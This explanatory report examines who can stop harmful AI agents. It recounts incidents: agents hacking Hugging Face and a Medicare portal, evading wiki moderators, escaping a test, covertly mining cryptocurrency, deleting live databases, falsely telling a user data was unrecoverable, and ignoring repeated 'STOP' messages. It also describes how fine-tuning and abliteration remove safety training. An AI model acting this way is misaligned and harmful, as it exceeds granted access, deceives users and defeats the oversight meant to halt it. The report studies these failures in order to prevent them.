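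This is evidence that an ordinary customer's agent is less likely to behave this way. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it ran them already knowing what to look for. Developers also have good reason to test models without safeguards, since they can't otherwise learn what the models can do. During such a test, outsiders depend on the developer to contain the model and on its staff to stop the test if necessary.

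A hundredfold reduction might also be too small for agents that share their discoveries. A single agent found the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds were using it. If only seven of the 700 attackers had gone ahead, they would probably have done less, but they might still have got in.

OpenAI now also monitors its own tests with a system that reads agents' written reasoning, and says this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June there was no such default, and someone had to make the case for stopping.

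The known times show roughly how much the rule would have helped. Following it after the 27 June alert would have paused the test two weeks before the break-in. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 11 July, if the first sign of trouble had been the first leak from Hugging Face, a pause an hour later would have come too late to keep agents from posting the stolen credentials to their message board, which they did 26 minutes after the leak. It would still have come well before 16:07, when they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

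All of this depends on staff following the rule even when an alert looks routine and a pause would interrupt valuable work. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

### Agents that finished before anyone noticed

The attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but it was not the only incident of its kind. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

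One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

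OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw it the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Investigators have found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called the situation unacceptable and criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox.

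By August there was no agent left to stop, but the portal still had a vulnerability that only Services Australia could fix, and it could not start until it knew about the problem. The first 54 days show how poorly OpenAI could monitor its agents. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already had the information.

In a third OpenAI case, outsiders noticed first. In June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents were using to exchange messages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. Researchers who studied the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI was able to quickly stop activity that the moderators had been unable to stop by deleting pages.

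Anthropic's record has similar gaps. It reported on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably caused the police little trouble, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

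The operator and the developer were different organisations in a July 2026 test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. With internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so such a warning would not have replaced the need for someone able to stop the agent.

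| Incident | Who noticed | Who stopped it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: access to its systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 58 hours from the first leak to the last recorded action |
| Hugging Face: the agents themselves | OpenAI | OpenAI | 23 days from the first alert; 9 from the first leak |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Nobody; the agent had finished | Up to 54 days to notice, 83 to tell the agency |
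| German wiki | The wiki's moderators | Probably OpenAI | Unclear |
| False police tip | Apparently Anthropic | Nobody; it was a single submission | About two months to detect and report |
| UK institute's test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the institute published its analysis about three months later |

The table probably makes developers look faster than they were, since it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records. A developer that does not search could miss a similar breach, and the delay would then be missing from the table.

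Stopping the agents faster would not have protected the Medicare portal or the Philadelphia police, because each agent did its damage in one short task that appeared to have finished normally. The developers could have prevented both incidents by withholding access to live websites, and they have since restricted it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI now bars its high-risk tests from the open internet and allows only a cached service when a task requires it.

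## Who can stop an agent built on a downloaded or fine-tuned model?

Whoever runs the computer that holds a model's weights, its trained parameters, can stop an agent built on a downloaded or fine-tuned model. That may be the original developer, a cloud company or a person with a powerful machine at home. A fine-tuner can cut off the model only if they also run it or control the account it runs on. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a fine-tuner halting harm done with someone else's copy of the model.

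### Three places to keep a model

Suppose the furniture shop's agent uses a model that a fine-tuner trained on old customer-service exchanges, in which staff were quick to cancel orders. The agent mistakes too many complaints for cancellation requests. Who can cut off the model depends on where it runs.

| Where the fine-tuned model runs | Who can cut it off | What happens to copies |
|---|---|---|
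| The original developer's servers | The developer; the fine-tuner, by deleting its version | There are normally no copies elsewhere |
| Servers of the fine-tuner or a cloud company | Whoever runs the service; the cloud company beneath it | Any copy that someone has downloaded still works |
| The user's own hardware | The user | Each copy runs until its own operator stops it |

In the first arrangement, the fine-tuner sends training examples to the developer and gets access to the fine-tuned model, but never receives the weights. The developer can still suspend the fine-tuner's account, as with any hosted model. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working too.

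The developer may need the power to stop an agent built on its model, because fine-tuning can undo its safety work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with many requests it had previously refused. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could have shut down the altered version.

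When a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in the cloud, the original developer cannot shut it down and may not know that it exists. The business can end the program, and the cloud company can shut down the server. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises the question of who should pay if such an agent harms another company, which is harder to answer than who could stop it.

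In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that attackers had emailed a malicious program called LameHug to government bodies. On infected computers, the program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents, then ran them. Because it reached the model through Hugging Face's API, Hugging Face could revoke the attackers' keys, but Alibaba had no keys to revoke. The attackers seem to have prepared for revocation, since security researchers at SentinelLABS found 284 Hugging Face keys in the program. Victims could end the attack on their own machines by removing the program, whichever model it used.

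In the third arrangement there is no key to revoke. If the user wants the harm to continue, no other party in the supply chain can switch off the model. Outsiders can still cut off other things the agent needs, such as its internet connection and its accounts on other services.

Some agents use several models. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. Its anonymous operator kept it running for six more days. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), he reports that the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that cut the operator off would have removed only one of those models. Shambaugh doesn't say whether any were open-weight, but an operator with a downloaded model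 in reserve could have kept the agent running even if every provider had cut off access.

### What a fine-tuner controls

A fine-tuner chooses the training examples, decides who gets the fine-tuned model and can issue a corrected version. IMDA observes that parties further down the supply chain have less opportunity to change an agent's base behaviour. Fine-tuners are a partial exception because they can change behaviour that the developer built in.

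Some people remove an open-weight model's refusals by "abliterating" it, which means finding the internal pattern associated with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, describes a pilot test of how readily models assist terrorists. The abliterated models had almost no guardrails left. The original developers' safety training therefore offered little protection, and the developers could not take back the altered copies.

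In the furniture case, the fine-tuner could remove the misleading examples, train a better version and withdraw the old one. But a shop that had already downloaded the old version would go on cancelling orders until someone there installed the new one. If the fine-tuner instead ran the model on its own servers, it could replace the faulty version for every shop at once. A fine-tuner's ability to stop an agent therefore depends largely on whether it chose, before anything went wrong, to hand out the weights or only provide access to the model.

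It would also have to learn of the fault. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from how several companies' technologies interact, and appear only once someone uses the system. A model that is too quick to recommend cancellation does little damage until a deployer connects it to an order system. A fine-tuner that published its model for anyone to download may have no list of users to warn.

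### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest recent incident involving further training happened inside the organisation doing the training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the making of ROME, an agent model built by further training an existing language model. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

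The team first suspected a badly configured system or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team matched the firewall's timestamps to its own training records, it found that the agent had started these actions itself, although no task called for them. The agent had diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened the kind of connection to an outside computer that can let someone back in past a firewall.

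The cloud company's firewall detected the harm, and the training team traced it. The team was running the training and could have stopped it, but does not report cutting any episode short. Some episodes may have ended only because the task did. Afterwards the team built training examples containing security traps to teach the model to choose safe actions. A fine-tuner can change a model's future behaviour this way, but this would not have stopped a copy already mining on someone else's machine.

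Open-weight models also misbehave in tests. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment in August 2026 and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. If the testers were running K3 on their own machines, only they could have stopped it.

### Removing the download

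A site that offers models for download can remove a model, which prevents new downloads from that site, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. In June 2022, Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an online forum notorious for abuse.

Removing a model from a hosting site can occasionally interrupt a running service. In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that page at startup stopped working until their owners pointed them to another copy. Users soon uploaded copies to the same site. Removal would hardly delay an operator who means harm, but it could protect people who have not yet downloaded a faulty model and would never have heard a warning about it.

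Hosting companies have more power when they run the model as well as store it. In the LameHug case, taking down the Qwen download page would have left existing copies working, while revoking the attackers' keys would have cut off their requests to the hosted model. Taking down the page would also have denied the download to honest users, who would have been affected by the revocation only if the attackers had stolen their keys.

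### Rules for people who modify models

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can become responsible for a high-risk system it did not build. This happens if the company rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that had none, including a general-purpose system. For example, a firm that turns a general chat system into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of the changed system, but it would have to supply information and reasonable technical help unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

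The new provider would then have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that broke the rules. If it had distributed the weights, it might be unable to disable the system. These duties will not apply before December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate test for anyone who modifies a general-purpose model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the modifier's duties as a provider cover only the modification.

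Few fine-tuners will come close to the threshold. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to use about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Fifty thousand customer emails of 200 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, or one 500,000th of what the fine-tuner would need. Even ROME's makers, who used about 800 billion tokens in the first phase of their training, would have reached only about 5% of the original compute on these assumptions.

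The threshold spares thousands of small modifiers from paperwork that would be of little use to regulators. But it is based on how much compute a change takes, not how dangerous the change is. Abliteration takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model, as did Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten examples. The guidelines therefore leave out some of the people who do most to make a model dangerous. Lowering the threshold would make more of them accountable, but would not give anyone a way to stop the copies they had released.

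California's legislature addressed that limit in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy or modified version they controlled. The bill's sponsor added the words about control after open-source developers objected that they could not switch off other people's copies. As a result, the bill would not have required developers to stop an agent running on downloaded weights. Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds, including that a focus on the largest models could overlook dangerous smaller ones.

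### Prevention in place of recall: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that cannot recall a model has its last chance to limit the harm before it publishes the weights. Moonshot used that chance with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. It made the model available through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone during those twelve days, but once the weights were public, it could cut off only its own customers.

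Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It had three attempts to make the program run commands of the agent's choosing. Constantin reports these scores:

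| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and an attacker could keep trying after the third attempt. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a far better hacking tool than K3, and Moonshot cannot take it back.

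Moonshot's defence is that it aims to avoid pushing open models beyond what the best available models of any kind can already do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro added little for attackers who already had DeepSeek's open model, which was stronger on this test. But a developer that measures itself against its rivals will allow more hacking ability each time a rival improves, so the standard slows the release of dangerous abilities without ruling any of them out.

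Someone could also try to train the missing skills back in. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that this can be hard. They kept text relevant to biological weapons out of small models' training from the beginning, and the models withstood later fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Moonshot's removal was less thorough. By Maier's account, it covered only later stages of training, on the same base model as K3, so fine-tuning may restore K3.1 Pro's missing skills more easily.

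Some developers also attach conditions to their weights. Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. The licence may give Moonshot grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but anonymous attackers have little reason to comply.

### Should developers publish weights at all?

The main argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can quickly add a filter. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a safer version, and those who want the dangerous ability will not switch to it.

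Victims, however, may need a model that no one else can restrict. Hosted models refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work after the July attack, and Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, and notes that this also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, on its own systems, whereas a hosted model would have required sending it to another company.

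Businesses that run downloaded models also gain some independence. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access within hours through no fault of their own, while a business running a downloaded model would have kept its access. This independence protects businesses from unnecessary shutdowns, but it also protects attackers when a shutdown is necessary.

Commercial interests also influence this debate. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Nvidia's motives do not change what happened at Hugging Face, but one successful defence is weak evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers.

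The two sides conflict less over older models than over the newest. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run itself, but not necessarily the strongest one. Keeping open releases some months behind the best hosted models would preserve much of that benefit and give defenders time to find and fix flaws with the stronger models first. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder. That may be enough time for a company with its own security staff, but the furniture shop, which installs updates irregularly, would probably still be exposed.

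## Can the company that deploys an agent stop it?

The company that deploys an agent can stop it more precisely than any other party, as long as the agent runs on the company's own servers. The company can pause one customer's agent, or remove one of that agent's tools, without interrupting service to anyone else. It has far less power over an agent that runs on a customer's computer with the customer's credentials. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted live databases before anyone could intervene, so the outcome depended on what the deployer and the host had set up beforehand.

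### What the deployer runs

The deployer runs the program that calls the model and carries out the actions the model requests, perhaps hundreds in a long task. The program can carry out each request, refuse it or hold it until a person approves, so the deployer has a chance to prevent every action.

In the furniture case, the deployer chooses which tools the agent gets, how many orders it may cancel and which actions need approval. The deployer also keeps the log and usually supplies the stop button on the shop's screen. If the agent starts cancelling the wrong orders, the deployer can take away its power to cancel and still let it answer questions about delivery dates. The deployer can also clear any cancellations waiting in its own queue. The developer could only revoke the deployer's key, which every shop might depend on. The shop could withdraw the agent's password, but then the agent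 could not look up orders either.

The deployer still has to learn that something is wrong. Its log would list 600 cancellations without showing which ones the customers wanted, and a small software company may have nobody on duty at night. These are good reasons to give the shop its own stop button.

The deployer loses most of its power to stop an agent when the agent runs on the customer's machine, as many coding agents do. The program reads files and sends commands from that machine, using whatever credentials it finds there. If requests to the model pass through the deployer's servers, the deployer can prevent the next step by suspending the customer's account. But it can't recall a command that has already gone from the customer's computer to another company, and it may not know about the command until the customer complains. The deployer mainly has influence through the program's design,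 especially which commands run without approval, but customers can often change those settings.

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database that the company's customers were using. Four parties had some power over the agent or the data.

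| Party | Role | What it could have done beforehand | What it could do after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Train the model to ask before destructive steps | Nothing that would bring back the data |
| Cursor | Deployer of the coding agent | Hold the command until a person approved it | Prevent further commands |
| PocketOS | End user | Keep powerful credentials off the machine and a recent backup elsewhere | Alert the host and rebuild records by hand |
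| Railway | Host of the database | Delay the deletion | Restore the data |

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. With one command to Railway, the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

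Nobody could have stopped the deletion once it started. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had been over for nearly all of that time. The last chance to stop it was after Cursor's program received the model's request and before it ran the command.

Cursor offers safeguards at that point, according to Crane. He quotes its documentation on guardrails that can block commands harmful to live systems, and describes a "Plan Mode" that is meant to restrict the agent to reading until a person approves. He does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If the setting was on, Cursor's safeguard failed. If someone had turned it off, the customer had declined a protection that Cursor offered. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

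The agent had written instructions against destructive actions from both Cursor and PocketOS. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model and that the systems around it have to enforce them. He cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode. A stop control should therefore act on the program that runs the commands, since a message to the model may have no effect.

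### How much of the account is certain

Several details come only from Crane, including the nine seconds and what the agent was trying to do. He also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model produces such text afterwards in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and that customers had no way to undo it. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it.

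The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the token creation process did not make this obvious. Both may be partly right, because the restrictions he lists for these tokens limit where a token works but not what it may do there. A token limited to the staging environment might have protected the live data, but one limited to the whole project probably would not have.

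Sources also differ on the date. Crane puts the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would make it 25 April. Crane published his post on 25 April, so 24 April is more likely.

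The exact length of the outage is unclear. Euronews (2026) and others report 30 hours or more, but when Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was already running again on a three-month-old backup. Everything since that backup was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. It took about two days to get the missing data back, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

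### How Railway reversed the deletion

Only Railway could reverse the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, which would be about 1% of the time that PocketOS was without its data. But Crane's post, written before the recovery, already quotes a reply from Cooper, so it is unclear when the 30 minutes began.

Part of the delay probably came from confusion about whether recovery was possible. After the deletion, PocketOS's backups looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups. But Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, which Abdelwahab says it does for every customer.

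Another customer seems to have fared worse after losing a volume through the same API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. The customer asked on Railway's support forum whether any copy survived. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS case. The thread also suggests that customers cannot rely on the host for an emergency restoration if their complaints attract less attention than Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views.

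A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway delays the deletion of backups too. Had these delays been in place, Crane could have undone the damage himself within minutes of noticing it.

Railway also recommends that AI agents use its own connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This protects the data only if the agent can't find an unsafe way in, and the PocketOS agent got in with a token it found in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using the connection can't go rogue is therefore too strong. The 48-hour delay, by contrast, applies to a deletion whether or not the agent uses the connection.

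### Replit: when the deployer is also the host

Replit, whose agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, was in a better position than Cursor to intervene. The agent builds apps that run on Replit's platform, so the company was both deployer and host and could change the agent's access without anyone else's help.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, who was nine days into building an app. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands on the live database that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but he had no control that would enforce it.

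The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack criticises him for accepting the agent's answer. The mistake was easy to make because he was relying for help on the same agent that had caused the damage. Anyone in his position should check the host's documentation or ask its staff before giving up on the data.

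The design fault was that Replit used one database for both testing and live customers, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Within days, Replit had begun to separate the two. It also promised better restoration and a mode for planning without making changes, which it has since delivered, according to Tessl. Lemkin was to receive compensation, according to heise online.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, in which the agent can change the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. When the customer publishes the app, changes to the test database's structure carry over to the live one, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and asks for approval. If a customer removes a whole live database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days afterward.

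This restriction is much stronger than an instruction to the model, because the agent has no permission to break the rule. However, a customer can still approve a harmful change without reading the warning. The restriction covers databases that Replit manages, but would probably not protect one at another company if the agent could find its password. Replit also took until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, to shut down a legacy arrangement in which copied apps and their published versions shared a database.

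Restoration also has limits. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, mentioned a one-click restore for a whole project. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now says that rolling back a project leaves its databases unchanged by default. The customer can choose to include the test database but has to restore the live one separately, so rolling back the project would not recover records deleted from the live database.

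### Safeguards for harm that is faster than people

A stop button can still help with some fast harm. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed. If the deletions were evenly spaced, someone who pressed stop after ten seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of the files. Nobody could step in partway if an agent deleted a database with a single command.

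The most reliable protection is to withhold the permission an agent would need to cause the harm. An agent with access to the server that held a TV show's finished season reportedly erased the season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). If the agent had been able to read the files but not delete them, the season would have stayed intact, however badly the agent misunderstood its task. But withholding permissions limits what an agent can do, and someone has to anticipate the danger.

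When an agent needs a permission, the deployer can limit how often the agent uses it. The furniture agent cancelled 20 orders a minute, so a cap of 50 cancellations an hour would have stopped it after two and a half minutes. If the shop had recovered the same share of orders, it would have permanently lost ten instead of 120. A cap does not help when a single deletion can destroy everything.

A confirmation step works against a single deletion, because the command waits until a person decides. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to complete the step itself, and suggests approval by text message or email. But people stop reading requests that arrive too often. An employee approving every cancellation by the furniture agent would have to judge one every three seconds. Confirmation therefore suits rare and drastic actions, if the deployer's program can recognise them. The command that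 deleted PocketOS's data was an ordinary web request, so a filter looking only for the usual file-deletion commands would have missed it.

A company can delay deletions without any such foresight about the agent. If the order-software company had held each cancellation for an hour before it took effect, the shop, which needed 30 minutes to stop the agent, could have restored all 600 orders. If the shop had needed 90 minutes, the first 600 cancellations would already have gone through. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the problem, and Railway's 48 hours would cover most of a weekend. But customers with a good reason to erase something quickly have to wait, and the live service may stay down until someone reverses the deletion.

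Railway's delay on deletions also covers only whole volumes. It might not help if an agent left the volume in place and deleted the records inside it, which is closer to what happened to Lemkin. To recover those records, the customer needs backups made before the mistake and stored where the agent's credentials don't work. A delay on deletions can't recall an email or a payment, so the deployer has to rely on permissions, caps and confirmation for those.

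### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty falls on the provider, the software company in the furniture case. The provider must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the business using the system to put in place, or both.

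Under Article 26(5), a business that uses the system must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The business therefore has to decide when to stop the system, using a control that the provider has to supply. That is sensible where the business sees the harm first, but it depends on the control working.

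Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices.

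An ordinary coding agent would fall outside the high-risk categories even then. If the rules had covered Cursor, a stop button still would not have saved PocketOS's database, and suspending use afterwards could only have prevented a second deletion. Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is a more useful model. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A similar rule for agents would require a person to approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

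## Can the person using an agent stop it?

The person using an agent can usually stop it by ending its program or revoking its credentials, but often learns of the harm too late. Two incidents in 2026 involved OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. One user had to run to her computer to stop the agent from deleting her email. Another learned only afterwards that his agent had taken a stranger's place on a waiting list, and he could not return the place.

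Users give OpenClaw orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The agent is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, according to Krebs on Security (2026). No company runs OpenClaw for its users, so each user is in effect also the deployer and has a deployer's controls.

Few users have the staff or security habits of a deployer. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks far too many people install OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it from the rest of the device.

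### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages in bulk.

A screenshot that the software developer Willison (2026) republished shows Yue trying to stop the agent by chat. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini running the agent and killed every process on it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without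 permission*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

People can normally recover trashed and archived email for a while, so most of this harm was probably reversible. Yue was also lucky to be near the computer. If she had been on a train, her best option would probably have been to withdraw OpenClaw's access in her email account's settings. That can work from a phone, but messages keep disappearing until it is done, so the user has to know where to look.

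### Why her messages did not work

Yue blames the deletions on compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's text grows with every email it reads. When the text approaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains. Yue concluded that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which her test inbox was too small to do, and that the summary had left out her earlier instruction to wait for her approval. If so, the model was working from text that still described the clean-up but no longer mentioned her approval.

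This is plausible, though it is Yue's own diagnosis. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did, and that it had violated the instruction. She had restated it in the question, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the model's context during the deletions.

Compaction could not have removed a limit on the agent's permissions. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to her email would have been enough. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

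Her stop messages failed for a different reason. A chat message is more text for the model to read. The program may not pass it on until the current step ends, and the model may carry on anyway. Killing the program does not depend on how the model responds.

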